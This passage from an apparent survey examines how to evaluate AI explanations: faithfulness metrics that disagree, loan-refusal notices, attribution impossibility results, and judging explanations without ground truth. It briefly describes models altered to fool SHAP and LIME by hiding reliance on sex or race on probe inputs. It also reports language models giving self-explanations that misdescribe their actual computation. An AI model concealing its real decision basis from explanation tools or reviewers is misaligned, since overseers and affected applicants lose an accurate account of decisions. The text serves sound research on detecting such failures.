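The claim that unfaithful explanations are unsafe to act on is harder to reconcile with the claim that we should treat self-explanations as arguments instead of reports. Whether an argument is enough depends on how the officer uses it. If the officer ignores the recommendation and weighs only the argument, its facts must be true and its reasoning sound, but its origin doesn't matter. An officer who read the note about income and savings this way might well have found it too weak to justify a refusal. But banks use these models because their recommendations carry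 weight. An officer who thinks "the model is usually right, and these are its reasons" needs them to be the model's real reasons.

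## Why tests of faithfulness disagree

Researchers have proposed many ways to score an explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model's behaviour, but an explanation that ranks first on one score can rank last on another. This makes it hard for a bank to use the scores to choose which explanations to show its officers, even though it can run its own model as often as it likes, including on invented applicants. The disagreement might mean that some of the scores are faulty or that "faithful" is too vague a word to measure.

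The hint tests apply to language models that explain themselves. Most tests of feature attributions and rationales work by changing the inputs and recording what happens to the output.

### Enough for a refusal, or necessary for it

Suppose the bank replaces its points system with a neural network that uses the same three inputs and gives each applicant a refusal score between 0 and 1. The engineers run it on the woman with the missed payment. They then remove some of her details by replacing them with neutral values, such as the average applicant's, and run the network again.

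| Inputs the network receives | Refusal score |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.90 |
| Low income only | 0.70 |
| Everything except low income | 0.85 |
| Missed payment only | 0.40 |
| Everything except the missed payment | 0.75 |

One rationale for the refusal names her low income, and another names the missed payment. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, discuss two formulas that could decide between them. Here s(x) is the score with all the inputs and R is the rationale:

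sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

Sufficiency is how far the score drops when the network receives only the rationale, so lower is better. It is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 for low income and 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 for the missed payment, so low income is the better rationale by this measure.

Comprehensiveness is how much the score drops when the engineers remove the rationale, so a larger drop is better. Removing low income lowers the score by 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, and removing the missed payment lowers it by 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15, so the missed payment does better on this test.

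The tests disagree because savings can partly substitute for income. When the engineers remove only her income, the network still has her savings of $1,000, and the score barely moves. When they remove both income and savings, leaving only the missed payment, the score falls by 0.50. So her low income is nearly enough to produce a high score by itself, but the score stays high without it. The missed payment produces a much lower score by itself, though the other inputs can't fully make up for its removal.

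A third test, infidelity, applies to feature attributions. Let φ be the list of attributions and I a change to the inputs:

infidelity = average over I of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

The term φ·I is the drop in the score that the attributions predict. If each change only removes inputs, φ·I is the sum of those inputs' attributions. The term in square brackets is the actual drop. Infidelity is therefore the average squared error of these predictions, and lower is better.

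Suppose that removing savings alone also lowers the woman's score by 0.05. Attributions of 0.05 for income, 0.05 for savings and 0.15 for the missed payment predict the effect of every single removal exactly, so their infidelity is 0. Attributions of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.15 have an infidelity of about 0.03. But the engineers might prefer to remove income and savings together, since people who are short of one are often short of the other. Removing both lowers the score by 0.50. The second set predicts this drop exactly, while the first predicts 0.10 and has an infidelity of 0.16, so the same formula now ranks the second set higher.

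No list of three numbers can get all these removals right, because income and savings would have to count for 0.05 each but 0.50 together. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves more generally that one group of correlated features in a very simple model is enough to make separate attributions fail. It proposes giving the group a single number, which here would be 0.50 for "income and savings".

### Three choices inside every test

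Shanklin and colleagues give a precise definition of a reversal. Two tests are *rank-non-equivalent* if, for some model and some case, there are two explanations of the same output that the tests put in opposite orders. They prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness all conflict in this way, using an invented model with four inputs and a score of 20. Three attributions of the same output get these results (for the last two tests, the rationale is the two inputs with the highest attributions):

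| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| B | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| C | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each attribution does best on one test. The model is ordinary in that adding an input never lowers its score. As in the loan example, the tests disagree because some inputs interact. Removing C's top two inputs one at a time lowers the score by only 2 and 1, but removing both together lowers it by 19.

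A single example satisfies the definition, so the proof shows that reversals are possible but not how common they are. Other researchers have found conflicts between tests in practice. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* documents them for classification of data in tables. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that two tests of language models' self-explanations disagreed on about 48% of the cases in one set of questions.

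To show where the conflicts come from, Shanklin and colleagues break each test into three choices. Somebody has to choose the comparisons (which altered versions of the case to run), the assessment (what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour) and the aggregation (how to combine the results into one number). They rewrite eight published tests in this form, including these six:

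| Test | Comparisons | Counts in the explanation's favour | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes to the inputs | The attributions predict the change in score | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Removal of random sets of inputs, all the same size | Sets with larger attributions cause larger drops | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Removal of the rationale | The score drops | None needed |
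| Sufficiency | Removal of everything else | The score stays high | None needed |
| Prediction gap on important features | Random noise in the top-ranked inputs | The score moves a lot | Average |
| Prediction gap on unimportant features | Random noise in the other inputs | The score hardly moves | Average |

They argue that we should expect conflicts because nobody can check whether an explanation is accurate without first deciding what it means. "Low income" might mean that her income was enough for the refusal or that the refusal depended on it. Requiring explanations to be faithful doesn't settle which meaning to test, so the choice has to depend on how people will use the explanation.

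### US notices of credit refusal

Shanklin and colleagues try this out on the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. The duty dates from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and Regulation B sets out the details. A notice must state the "principal reasons" for the refusal. According to the official interpretation, these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. However, the lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and it can choose its own method of picking the reasons.

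In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the regulator, confirmed that the duty applies in full to complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025 and changed other parts of Regulation B in 2026, but the duty and the official interpretation remain in effect.

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to pick the reasons given in a refusal notice, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. A program starts with a reference applicant whom the model would approve, changes that applicant's details to the refused applicant's one factor at a time, and records how much each change moves the score. Because the effect of a change can depend on earlier ones, the program averages each factor's effect over every possible order. These averages are Shapley values measured from a single reference, and the notice lists the factors with the largest ones.

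Even for a model that anyone can read, the explanation depends on the choice of reference. Under the bank's original points system, comparing the woman with an applicant who has no deductions attributes 25 points of her shortfall to the missed payment, 10 to income and 8 to savings. Comparing her with the neighbour, who also missed a payment but passed with exactly 70 points, attributes 10 points to income, 3 to savings and none to the missed payment. Both lists are correct, but a notice based on the neighbour would not mention the missed payment, so she would have no reason to check the entry and discover the clerk's mistake.

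Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference near the pass mark, because the notice has to explain why the lender refused the applicant rather than approving them. One of the regulation's examples compares applicants with the average of those at or slightly above the pass mark. Wells Fargo's researchers allow for such a reference, but their illustration uses a much stronger applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every input.

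The neighbour is exactly on the pass mark, so being near it isn't enough to make someone a good comparison. The average in the regulation's example is safer. If one in five applicants near the pass mark had missed a payment, their average deduction for it would be 5 points. The woman's deduction would be 20 points larger, and the missed payment would return to the top of her notice.

The other difficulty is how to treat factors that work together. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file. The Wells Fargo method splits the 4 points equally, 2 each, so a notice with two reasons names the late payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would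 lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the figure for credit use is wrong, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking each factor by the effect of changing it alone would solve this problem, but it fails when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty. Changing just one then has no effect, so neither counts as a reason. The family in Arunkumar V's study, whose assets and home each ruled them out of public housing, would get a notice that listed no reasons. Shanklin and colleagues don't offer a rule that handles both cases, but they ask lenders to state and defend their choices, which would at least let a regulator see what a notice means.

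### When methods give different reasons

Most people who use explanations never run a faithfulness test. They notice the problem when two explanation methods give different reasons for the same output. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method to explain a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One data scientist had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

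The interviewees cared little about the exact numbers, which 24 of them considered impossible to compare across methods. They looked at which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the output. Krishna and colleagues based their measures on these comparisons. The simplest, feature agreement, is the number of features that appear in both top-*k* lists, divided by *k*. If one method's top two are the missed payment and income, and another's are the missed payment and savings, the agreement is 1/2.

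In one study, six popular explanation methods frequently disagreed on four real datasets. Twenty-four data scientists were then shown conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many of these conflicts to choices that users rarely see. For example, to work out what the woman's income contributes, a program has to run the network with her savings replaced by other values. It could draw those values from all past applicants, or only from those with incomes like hers, who mostly have low savings too. The two approaches give the same result only if the inputs are unrelated. With the second, savings can get credit even if the network doesn't use them, because they are related to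 income. Sarpong and Commey conclude that it is usually a mistake to ask which of two attributions is correct.

The choice of explanation method can also affect which model appears most stable. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three image models to recognize lung disease on chest X-rays, then measured how much each model's heatmaps from before and after a second round of training overlapped. They used only X-rays that all three models classified correctly both times. With one heatmap method, InceptionV3 was the most stable (an overlap of 0.78, against 0.70 for DenseNet201). With another, DenseNet201 led InceptionV3 by 0.69 to 0.64. Elangovan and Ting call this a complete reversal, which overstates the change, since the third model came last both times. Still, a company that wanted to present InceptionV3 as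 the stable choice could do so by reporting only the first method.

### What an attribution can't tell you

The choice of settings explains only part of the trouble. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau and colleagues, 2022) covers methods with two common properties. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a reference output. Linearity means that if one model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference case to the real one. The theorems show that for fairly flexible models, including neural networks, such attributions can be no better than random guessing as a guide to how the model behaves.

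The argument can be simplified to a single input. Suppose the woman's refusal score is 0.90 with savings of $1,000 and would be 0.60 with the reference amount of $5,000. A complete method attributes 0.30 to savings, whatever the scores for amounts in between. Saving another $1,000 might lower her score to 0.80 in one network and raise it to 0.95 in another. The attribution is the same for both, so she can't use it to tell whether saving a little more would help.

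The theorems describe what can go wrong with a flexible model, and real networks may have fewer of these problems. They don't apply to the bank's points system, where extra savings never lower an applicant's score. But they explain how a correctly calculated attribution can still mislead someone who uses it to answer a question about small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a concrete question and then running the model to answer it. For the woman, that means entering $2,000 and reading the score.

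### Equally good models, different reasons

Even if a bank settled on one method and one test, the reasons would depend on which model it had bought. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) used SHAP to compare pairs of models that made the same predictions, on 24 datasets. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the two models' feature rankings had a correlation below 0.5. In one example, two models both rated a defendant as high-risk, but the main factor was prior convictions in one and age in the other.

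Models of the same type mostly agreed. The main disagreement was between models built from decision trees and linear models, which give each input a fixed weight. For example, a tree can learn that a missed payment matters more for people with low savings, while a linear model has to spread that effect over the separate inputs. Thackshanaramana proves that more data won't remove the disagreement when the real pattern contains such interactions.

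This result is not evidence against the explanations, since each may be perfectly faithful to its own model. "The same predictions" here means the same yes-or-no answers, and two models can refuse the same applicant for different reasons, just as two loan officers can. The result is more of a problem for the bank, which may have chosen between the models on a tiny difference in accuracy and, in doing so, decided what to tell the people it refuses.

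Inputs that rise and fall together cause a similar problem within one type of model. If income and savings carry almost the same information, a model trained on one sample of past loans may rely on income, and a model trained on another sample may rely on savings. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that no ranking of such inputs can at once be faithful, stay the same when the bank retrains its model, and put every pair of inputs in order. Their proofs are checked by computer, and as a remedy they propose averaging SHAP values over many trained models. The average is stable, but it describes the whole collection of models, while the applicant wants to know about the one that refused her.

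### Scoring explanations without an answer key

Disagreement between tests would matter less if researchers had correct explanations to compare against. For linear models, some researchers use the model's weights as the correct explanation. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, object that this holds every applicant's explanation to the same standard, although different factors may matter for different people. They also object to tests that add noise to the inputs, because the noise can produce applicants who couldn't exist, and the model's behaviour on them may tell us little about how it treats real ones.

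Their alternative, AXE, uses only real cases and the model's outputs for them. To score an explanation of one case, a program does the following:

1. It takes the *n* features with the largest attributions and ignores the rest.
2. It finds the *k* other cases that are most similar on those features.
3. It predicts the model's output for the original case from the outputs for these neighbours.

A method's score is the share of cases in which the prediction is right. Suppose a model refuses everyone with a recent missed payment and nobody else. If an explanation names the missed payment, the woman's neighbours will be other people who missed one, and the prediction will be correct. If it names her savings, the neighbours will include both people the model approved and people it refused.

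Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on models altered to deceive SHAP or LIME (another popular attribution method). The models decide real cases only by a protected attribute, such as sex in a lending dataset or race in criminal justice data, but the explanations point to a harmless feature. The deception works because both methods probe a model with artificial cases, and the altered model can use the harmless feature for those cases instead. In all ten set-ups, AXE scored explanations that named the protected attribute higher than those that named the harmless feature. The two prediction-gap tests failed in 10 of their 20 attempts. In a separate comparison on ordinary models, those tests also ranked randomly generated explanations surprisingly high.

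AXE has serious limits. Rawal and colleagues designed it for tables of data and yes-or-no outputs, and its users have to choose *n* and *k*. In one of their examples, four methods explain why a network predicted that a patient has diabetes. SHAP scores 1.0 and Integrated Gradients scores 0.8, a difference of one patient among the five neighbours.

The program also ignores whether an attribution is positive or negative, so an explanation that counted the missed payment in the woman's favour would get the same score as one that counted it against her. But when Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 19 considered a difference in direction a disagreement.

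Most importantly, AXE measures how well the named features predict the model's output, not whether the model used them. If nearly everyone with low savings also has a low income, an explanation that names savings will score well even for a model that uses only income. A lender that discriminated by sex could pass the test by naming an occupation whose workers are almost all women.

### Tests with known answers

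Nobody knows the correct heatmap for an ordinary photograph of a bird, because the model may use the background as well as the bird. Researchers can know the correct explanation if they build the test case themselves. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) uses images of circles, squares and triangles on busy backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books, so the correct heatmap should cover the shape. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) extends the approach to tables and time series and applies it to nine explanation methods.

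Even with controlled data, a model can learn to get the right answers in a way its builders didn't intend. *XAI-Units* (2025) therefore pairs artificial data with handmade models. The bank's points system would work well as such a model, because anyone can read the 25, 10 and 8 points from the rules.

But those numbers are only correct when the reference is an applicant with no deductions. With the neighbour as the reference, the right answer is 0, 10 and 3. So even when the model is known, researchers still have to decide what the attribution should measure. Success on a simple model also doesn't guarantee success on a large network. Failure is more informative, because a method that can't explain three deductions is unlikely to do better with a million weights. The same is true of faithfulness tests, which researchers can check on a simple model by seeing whether the correct explanation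 scores higher than a wrong one.

### Vague, faulty or answering different questions

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the eight tests they examine share one standard, which is whether the explanation fits the model's outputs on altered cases. In their view, the tests differ only in the details that the standard leaves open, so disagreement among these tests does not show that faithfulness lacks a single meaning.

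That agreement arises partly because their framework admits only tests that compare a model's outputs, which excludes tests that retrain the model or look inside it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku described adding 36 and 59 by carrying digits, its explanation would have predicted the right total for any similar sum, but it misdescribed the computation. Somebody who wants to know how the model reached its answer will call that explanation unfaithful, while somebody who only wants to know how the model behaves may not. Faithfulness therefore has at least two meanings, and a researcher should say which one a test is for.

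Some tests are clearly bad. Under any definition of faithfulness, random numbers are not a good explanation, and a harmless feature is not the reason for a decision that depended only on race. If a test rates such explanations highly, it should not be used on models of that kind.

Most of the conflicts in the loan examples arise because the tests and methods measure different things. Low income is nearly enough for a high refusal score, even though the score depends more on the missed payment. One way to tell such a conflict from a faulty test is to recalculate so that both methods measure the same quantity, with the same reference and the same inputs removed. If they still disagree, at least one of them is wrong.

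A bank could calculate everything first and then pick the question with the most convenient answer. To prevent this, the bank should choose a question that suits the person who will use the explanation, and do so before it sees the results.

The officer who has the card company's letter, for example, needs to know whether the network would still advise refusal if the payment had been on time. The engineers can correct the entry and run the network again, which gives a score of 0.75. If the bank refuses applicants who score 0.80 or more, the advice changes to approval, and the missed payment is the reason the officer needs. If it refuses everyone above 0.65, the letter doesn't change the advice, because the applicant's low income alone would give a score of 0.70.

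## Judging explanations when the decision has no agreed right answer

If a bank refuses a loan applicant on an AI system's advice, engineers can rerun the network, but they can't observe what would have happened if the bank had accepted her. Nobody will ever know whether the advice was right, and the explanation may give sensible reasons for a mistaken refusal.

In other decisions, the right answer can be missing for quite different reasons.

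### Four kinds of missing answer

Sometimes nobody knows the outcome yet. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *An Efficacy and Safety Study of INM-176* describes a phase III trial that compared INM-176, a herbal extract, with the standard drug donepezil in 280 people with Alzheimer-type dementia. An AI system could have predicted the result before the trial finished and explained its prediction, but nobody could have scored the prediction until the results were known.

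Other cases have a recorded answer, but it may be wrong. Natural language inference is a common test in which people read one sentence and decide whether a second sentence follows from it, contradicts it, or could be either true or false. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes an example about an author's hunches on what can go wrong in agency management. The second sentence calls the hunches unrealistic. One annotator chose "contradiction" because "It was not stated that the hunches were unrealistic". That reason supports answering that the sentence could be either true or false, so the label is probably a mistake, and a model that gave the better answer would be marked wrong.

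Experts can also disagree. Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transparency*, point out that news items often lie somewhere between clearly true and clearly false. Suppose an article reports that unemployment fell after a new law and suggests that the law caused the drop. One fact-checker might rate it true because all the figures are right, while another rates it misleading because unemployment was already falling.

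Some questions depend on values, such as whether a prison sentence is fair or a post is hateful. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab that three people each labelled as normal, offensive or hateful. The labellers' agreement was 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Two experts who labelled 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians reached 0.75, but they had only two labels to choose from.

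Waiting will usually settle the first kind of case, and checking again may settle the second. More evidence could help the fact-checkers agree, but it may not help people who agree on what a post says and disagree about what counts as hate.

### What stops working

Without an agreed right answer, researchers cannot reliably measure accuracy or whether people rely on AI advice appropriately. Suppose a moderator thinks a post is merely offensive, then changes their mind after AI advice calls it hateful. Of three people who labelled the post earlier, two chose "offensive" and one chose "hateful". If researchers treat the majority label as correct, the moderator has relied too much on the AI. But if they ask two more people and both choose "hateful", the majority label changes and the same decision counts as appropriate reliance.

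Comparing an explanation with human reasons has a different problem. Suppose three people agree that the post "send those parasites home" is hateful and mark the words that make it hateful. The first marks "parasites", the second marks "send" and "parasites", and the third marks "parasites" and "home". Researchers usually keep the words that a majority marked, which here leaves only "parasites". An AI explanation that marks "send" and "parasites" matches the second person exactly, but its intersection over union with the majority's rationale is only 1/2. The vote also removes the objection to demanding that people leave, which two of the three annotators shared but marked with different words.

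Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that a single reference explanation can reduce several valid perspectives to one standard. This matters more when people often have different reasons for the same answer.

### Same label, different reasons

People very often give different kinds of reasons for the same answer, even in a task that looks like simple logic. For *LiTEx* (2025), an annotator sorted explanations of 1,002 sentence pairs into eight kinds of reasoning, such as pointing out that something isn't mentioned or appealing to general knowledge. Each pair had one label and explanations from three people. The explanations for 613 pairs (61.2%) used more than one kind of reasoning. The figure was 78% when the second sentence followed from the first, and 48% when the first sentence left open whether the second was true.

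In one pair, two people marked the same words, "sweatshirt" and "tank top". One reasoned that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. A score based on marked words would treat these as the same explanation.

Those people explained a label that somebody else had chosen. Hong and colleagues applied the same eight categories to two datasets, VariErr and LiveNLI, in which people explained their own labels. They grouped the items by how far four annotators agreed on the label, then calculated how often two of the four explanations used the same kind of reasoning:

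| Labels from four annotators | VariErr: share of items | VariErr: same kind of reasoning | LiveNLI: share of items | LiveNLI: same kind of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 44% | 76% | 22% | 62% |
| Three against one | 29% | 60% | 35% | 56% |
| Two against two | 23% | 56% | 23% | 60% |
| Three different labels | 4% | 50% | 20% | 54% |

Even when all four annotators chose the same label, about a quarter of the pairs of explanations in VariErr and more than a third in LiveNLI used different kinds of reasoning. When the annotators used three different labels, about half of the pairs differed in their reasoning. When Hong and colleagues compared individual pairs of annotators, they found that people who reasoned the same way usually chose the same label, but people who chose the same label often reasoned differently.

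LiveNLI makes disagreement look more common than it is. According to *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), the dataset's builders mostly picked sentences that had divided earlier annotators. Those annotators were unanimous on only 12 of the 122 items. The eight categories are also coarse, so two explanations in the same category may still give different reasons.

The example about the author's hunches appears in both datasets, and the eight annotators split evenly between "contradiction" and leaving the question open. Their explanations are more informative than this tie. The four who left it open all said that the first sentence doesn't tell us whether the hunches were realistic. The other four gave these reasons:

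- Somebody who plans to write about a topic probably knows enough to have realistic hunches.
- The author gave evidence for the hunches.
- The hunches *could* be realistic, because the author provides potential evidence for them.
- Nobody said that the hunches were unrealistic.

The second reason rests on a misreading of the text, which mentions only what *would* be evidence for or against the hunches. The third and fourth are compatible with leaving the question open. Only the first is both consistent with the text and supports "contradiction", though not conclusively. Hong and colleagues present the fourth annotator as reaching the same label by different reasoning, but it seems more likely that the annotator made a mistake.

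We can find faults in the reasons given for a label without first deciding which label is right. VariErr uses this idea to separate errors from genuine disagreement. It contains 7,732 judgements of whether 1,933 explanations were valid, four for each explanation. *EVADE* (2025) uses language models to generate and validate explanations for the same purpose.

### More references

If people have several good reasons for an answer, evaluators can collect several of them. *LiTEx* compares each AI explanation with every human explanation of the same item and keeps the best score. With this method, the explanation that marked "send" and "parasites" would score 1 instead of 1/2.

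This is fairer, but an explanation can still score badly for giving a good reason that no annotator thought of, or score well for matching an annotator's mistake. Somebody has to remove the bad references first, and Herrewijnen and colleagues want subject experts to do it.

Muscato and colleagues instead give each word a weight based on how many people marked it. Here "parasites" would get 1, and "send" and "home" 1/3 each. They report that these "soft" rationales generally improve results, but their figures are mixed. One test measures how well a model ranks the words people marked above the others. On the English posts, the best model trained on soft labels and rationales scored 0.80, against 0.75 for the best one trained on majority votes. On the Brazilian comments, the corresponding scores were 0.81 and 0.83. Weights also can't show that "send" and "home" express the same objection, or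 that two people marked "tank top" for different reasons.

Human explanations are expensive, but using language models to write extra reference explanations could suggest a consensus that doesn't exist among people. In *Label and Explanation Variation in LLM-Based Annotation*, Kulmizev, Lombart and colleagues (2026) found that groups of models could produce a spread of labels similar to people's. However, the models' explanations were longer and much less varied in style than people's, and the models disagreed with each other in different patterns than people did.

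### Checking the facts and leaving the verdict open

An evaluator can also check the statements in an explanation without deciding whether its conclusion is right. Not every measure of misleading explanations does this. In *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (2026), a language model scores explanations of misinformation verdicts from 1 (not misleading) to 5 (very misleading), based on how well they match the recorded verdict. If the recorded verdict is that the unemployment article is true, an explanation with the conclusion that the article is misleading would get a bad score, even if all its statements about the earlier fall in unemployment are correct.

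The evaluator would do better to ask whether unemployment fell, whether it was already falling, and whether the article credits the law. The two fact-checkers would probably agree on all three answers. They disagree about how much a misleading suggestion matters when the figures are right, but the evaluator can find a false statement without settling that.

A fixed verdict also makes experiments harder to interpret. Schmitt and colleagues tested a fact-checking tool on 406 people, including journalists. One group saw only the AI's rating of each article. Another also saw highlighted passages and a readability score, and a third saw written explanations, produced by human experts instead of an AI. Both kinds of explanation made the tool seem clearer and more useful. Median accuracy was highest with the written explanations, but accuracy also varied more from person to person.

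Schmitt and colleagues suggest that the written explanations left more room for individual interpretation. If so, some of the variation may not be a fault, because a person who reads the reasons and disagrees with the recorded verdict on a borderline article counts as wrong, just like someone who misunderstood the explanation.

### Giving both sides, or judging the procedure

When informed people disagree, an explanation can give the reasons on each side. Herrewijnen and colleagues propose testing whether explanations from several perspectives lead groups to consider more arguments and keep them from settling too early. An evaluator could also check whether an explanation includes the main reasons that informed people give, which doesn't require picking a winner. (Whether two-sided explanations improve decisions is a question for experiments.)

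Giving reasons for both sides can create false balance. In the example about the hunches, an explanation with four reasons for each label would look fair, even though three of the reasons for "contradiction" are bad. Each side therefore needs the same checks as a one-sided explanation, and readers need to know if one side is much stronger.

Evaluators can also judge how a system reached its answer. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) uses a language model to score AI forecasts on five criteria: the choice of sources, the evidence taken from them, how well the reasoning combines that evidence, whether the prediction fits the reasoning, and whether the forecast accounts for uncertainty. Human raters used the same scheme. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did equally well at extracting evidence, but GPT-5 scored 0.95 points higher for combining it. A developer could learn this before any of the predicted events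 happened.

But the evaluator sees only the procedure given in the model's explanation. The hint tests showed that an explanation can leave out something that decided the model's answer. The evaluator may therefore give a good score to reasoning that played little part in the forecast.

### Explanation as evaluation

*Explanation as Evaluation* (Groth, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) proposes defining a system's performance as the aggregate quality of the explanations it gives for its outputs. The evaluator chooses which qualities matter, collects explanations while the system is in use, and then has people or language models score them.

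This approach is appealing because it needs no right answers, can continue after a system goes into use, and works in any field where a system can explain itself. Groth and colleagues compare it to how reviewers assess a scientific result or a legal case, by looking at the evidence and the reasoning.

They list 21 qualities to choose from, taken from research on arguments. The logical ones include validity (whether the conclusion follows from the premises), soundness (whether the premises are true or plausible) and consistency. The rhetorical ones include clarity, accessibility and persuasiveness. The list also includes completeness, fairness, and whether an argument deals with objections. For legal uses, they consider persuasiveness less important than validity and soundness.

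Their demonstration uses the INM-176 trial. They asked language models to explain why INM-176 is more effective than the standard treatment, and to do so in two ways. One set of explanations was supposed to be sound and coherent but unclear and unpersuasive. The other was supposed to be clear and persuasive but unsound and incoherent. Two language models then scored each set from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good), first from a default perspective and then as a lay user. In the table, the default score comes first and the lay user's score second:

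| Quality | Sound but unclear: GPT-4o-mini | Sound but unclear: Gemini 2.0 Flash | Clear but unsound: first judge | Clear but unsound: Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 4, 4 | 4, 3 | 1, 1 | 1, 3 |
| Coherence | 5, 4 | 4, 4 | 2, 2 | 2, 4 |
| Clarity | 3, 2 | 3, 2 | 3, 3 | 3, 5 |
| Persuasiveness | 3, 2 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 1, 4 |

(Groth and colleagues identify the first judge of the clear set as GPT in one place and as Gemini in another.)

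The paper's conclusion that the models recognized the intended qualities in almost all cases holds for soundness and coherence from the default perspective, but not for the rhetorical qualities. The default judges gave a clarity score of 3 both to explanations meant to be clear and to those meant to be unclear. They also rated the "persuasive" set less persuasive, perhaps because they detected that it was unsound.

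When Claude judged as a lay user, it recognized the clear and persuasive style but raised its soundness score from 1 to 3, citing a lack of medical knowledge. A hospital that used this judge to represent patients would rate a bad argument as fairly sound.

### A good argument for a wrong answer

A deeper problem with the demonstration is that a system would count as performing well if it produced the first set of explanations and badly if it produced the second, even though both sets argue for the same claim. INM-176 either is or isn't more effective than donepezil, whichever set the system produces.

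An outsider also cannot look up which answer is right. *Angelica gigas Nakai (Korean Dang-gui) Root Alcoholic Extracts in Health Promotion* (Lü, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the results of the trial have not appeared. There is still plenty of material for a good argument. An earlier trial and animal studies had promising results, and a compound in the extract inhibits the same enzyme as donepezil. An explanation could report all of this accurately and still support a false prediction. This must happen often in drug development, since Groth and colleagues note that fewer than one in ten clinical trials lead to a drug on the market, and most of the failures presumably began with a respectable case for the drug.

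To find out whether better explanations go with better answers, we need questions whose answers are known. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, used 55,463 forecasts that people made in a geopolitical forecasting tournament between 2011 and 2015, each with a written explanation. They scored a forecast by its squared error, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and compared it with the typical recent forecast on the same question:

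accuracy = (crowd forecast − outcome)² − (forecast − outcome)²

If the event happened, a forecast of 0.8 has a squared error of 0.04. If the crowd's forecast was 0.6, its squared error was 0.16, so the forecaster scores the difference, 0.12.

A language model scored each explanation on 60 patterns, such as using past data to estimate how often something happens, or oversimplifying a complex situation. A statistical model combined these into a single score, which accounted for about 4% of the variation in accuracy between single forecasts (a correlation of 0.19) and 26% of the variation between forecasters over a season (0.51). The scores were better at identifying weak forecasters than at picking out the best. Human ratings did worse on the part of the data that had them, with correlations of 0.07 for single forecasts and 0.40 for forecasters. Raters favoured longer explanations, although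 length was almost unrelated to a forecast's accuracy.

This gives some support to Groth and colleagues, who propose averaging over many explanations, but very little to a doctor who wants to judge one prediction by its explanation. The method also depends on right answers, because the statistical model learned from known outcomes how much weight to give each pattern. And the forecasters were people, who usually write down reasons they actually considered, whereas a language model can write a sound-looking case for whatever conclusion it is given, as the INM-176 demonstration shows.

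Evidence from language models is less encouraging. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tests models that act as judges and give a rationale for each verdict. Annotators tried to infer each verdict from its rationale. When a model's verdict disagreed with the human label, annotators inferred the model's verdict from 87% of the rationales and the human label from 2%. Checking whether the reasons fit the verdict would therefore have missed most of the models' mistakes.

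A judge that assesses the reasons themselves may not do much better. Arunkumar V found that when a refusal had several causes, language models rated 84% to 89% of explanations 4 or 5 out of 5 for giving correct reasons, even though many of those explanations would have led the applicant to another refusal.

A hospital could still use explanation scores if it first tested them on trials that finished after the model's training cutoff, checking whether predictions with low-scoring explanations were wrong more often. If they were, low scores would be a useful warning about predictions for trials still running. Judgments about whether a post is hateful can't be tested this way, because no later outcome shows whether they were right.

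### Which parts of truthfulness survive

Suppose an AI system gives a moderator this explanation: *The post is hateful. It compares immigrants to parasites, which our rules forbid, and nearly everyone would find it hateful.*

Most of this can be checked. The moderator can read the post to see whether it makes the comparison, and read the rules to see whether they forbid it. A survey could refute the claim about nearly everyone. If one person in three thinks the post is merely offensive, the explanation is wrong about how much people disagree, whoever is right about the post.

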